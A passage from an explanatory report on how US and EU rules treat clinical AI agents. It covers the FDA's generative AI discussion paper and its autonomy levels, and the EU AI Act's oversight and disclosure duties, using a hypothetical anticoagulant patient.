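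An agent that advised Mrs. Lind's doctor to restart her anticoagulant, and showed the guideline and her stroke score, might therefore qualify for the exemption. If it placed the order itself, it would be doing more than advising. The relaxed rule needs care in a case like hers, because whether only one option is appropriate can depend on what the patient wants. A developer who overlooks her preferences could sincerely believe that restarting the drug is the only reasonable choice.

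The exemption also depends on how a developer intends clinicians to use the software. Because of automation bias, an exempt product can end up making decisions that legally belong to a doctor.

Doctronic fits poorly into this scheme because its chatbot deals directly with patients. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the company regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and that its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Law professor Sara Gerke raised similar questions about Nolla Health, including whether its software is a medical device that needed federal review before the pilot began.

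### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on software built on models that generate text or other content. It proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence.

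| FDA level of activity | How it might apply to Mrs. Lind |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | The software shows her estimated risk of stroke |
| Action-directing | It recommends restarting the drug |
| Action-taking under a health professional's supervision | It prepares the order and places it once her doctor approves |
| Fully autonomous | It places the order on its own |

The levels resemble the familiar range from giving information to acting independently. Any eventual rule would need to define "supervision" precisely, because a doctor who approves an order beforehand protects Mrs. Lind far better than one who reads about it a week later.

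The second axis has a more basic limitation. It concerns *incorrect* outputs, so it could miss a plan that is medically correct but contradicts what Mrs. Lind wants. Regulators could also ask how much the choice depends on the patient's values, and require evidence that the software finds out what those values are.

The FDA is considering a form of assessment modelled loosely on medical training. Developers would first test a product on standard cases and then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software runs alongside real care without affecting it. Researchers could then count how often an agent plans something the treating doctor has deliberately ruled out, as long as they ask the doctor as well as checking the record.

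The agency also asks whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can reveal bleeds and deaths, but is much less likely to reveal treatment that patients would have declined.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA discusses AI agents separately, acknowledging that they may bring risks of their own and asking whether they need additional evaluation and oversight. The FDA proposes no distinct framework for agents and leaves open which of them are medical devices. This matters for agents like those in BABA-Bench, because the paperwork they do may fall outside device law even though it can expose a patient's records.

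Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that patients using a product without a clinician may need stronger protection because they are less able to recognise a medical error. But they can recognise a mistake about their own wishes better than anyone else, so a patient-facing agent should state what it has assumed about them.

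None of this is binding. The FDA says the paper is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency asked 26 questions in it and took comments until 19 October 2026. Covington points out that the key guidance took years to arrive after a similar discussion paper on AI in 2019.

### The EU AI Act's duties

The EU has binding rules, but the most relevant ones do not apply yet. Its AI Act treats an AI system in a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale, as it does for most software that guides treatment. Developers of these systems will have to give hospitals clear instructions that cover accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks, and make the systems' output interpretable.

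They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not require a person to approve every step. Oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting, so an agent may still act alone where the hospital can intervene in time.

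These duties were originally to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 August 2028. For uses that the Act lists separately as high-risk, such as emergency triage, it moves the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed leaving AI in medical devices mainly to device law.

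Since 2 August 2026, people who deal directly with an AI system must be told that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty would apply if an agent in the EU messaged Mrs. Lind about her anticoagulant, but not if it only drafted an order for her doctor. The Act also requires that people be informed when high-risk systems are used in decisions about them, but this covers only the listed uses, such as triage, and not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. Mrs. Lind could therefore take the tablet without learning that an agent had proposed it, unless her doctor told her or another law required the hospital to do so.
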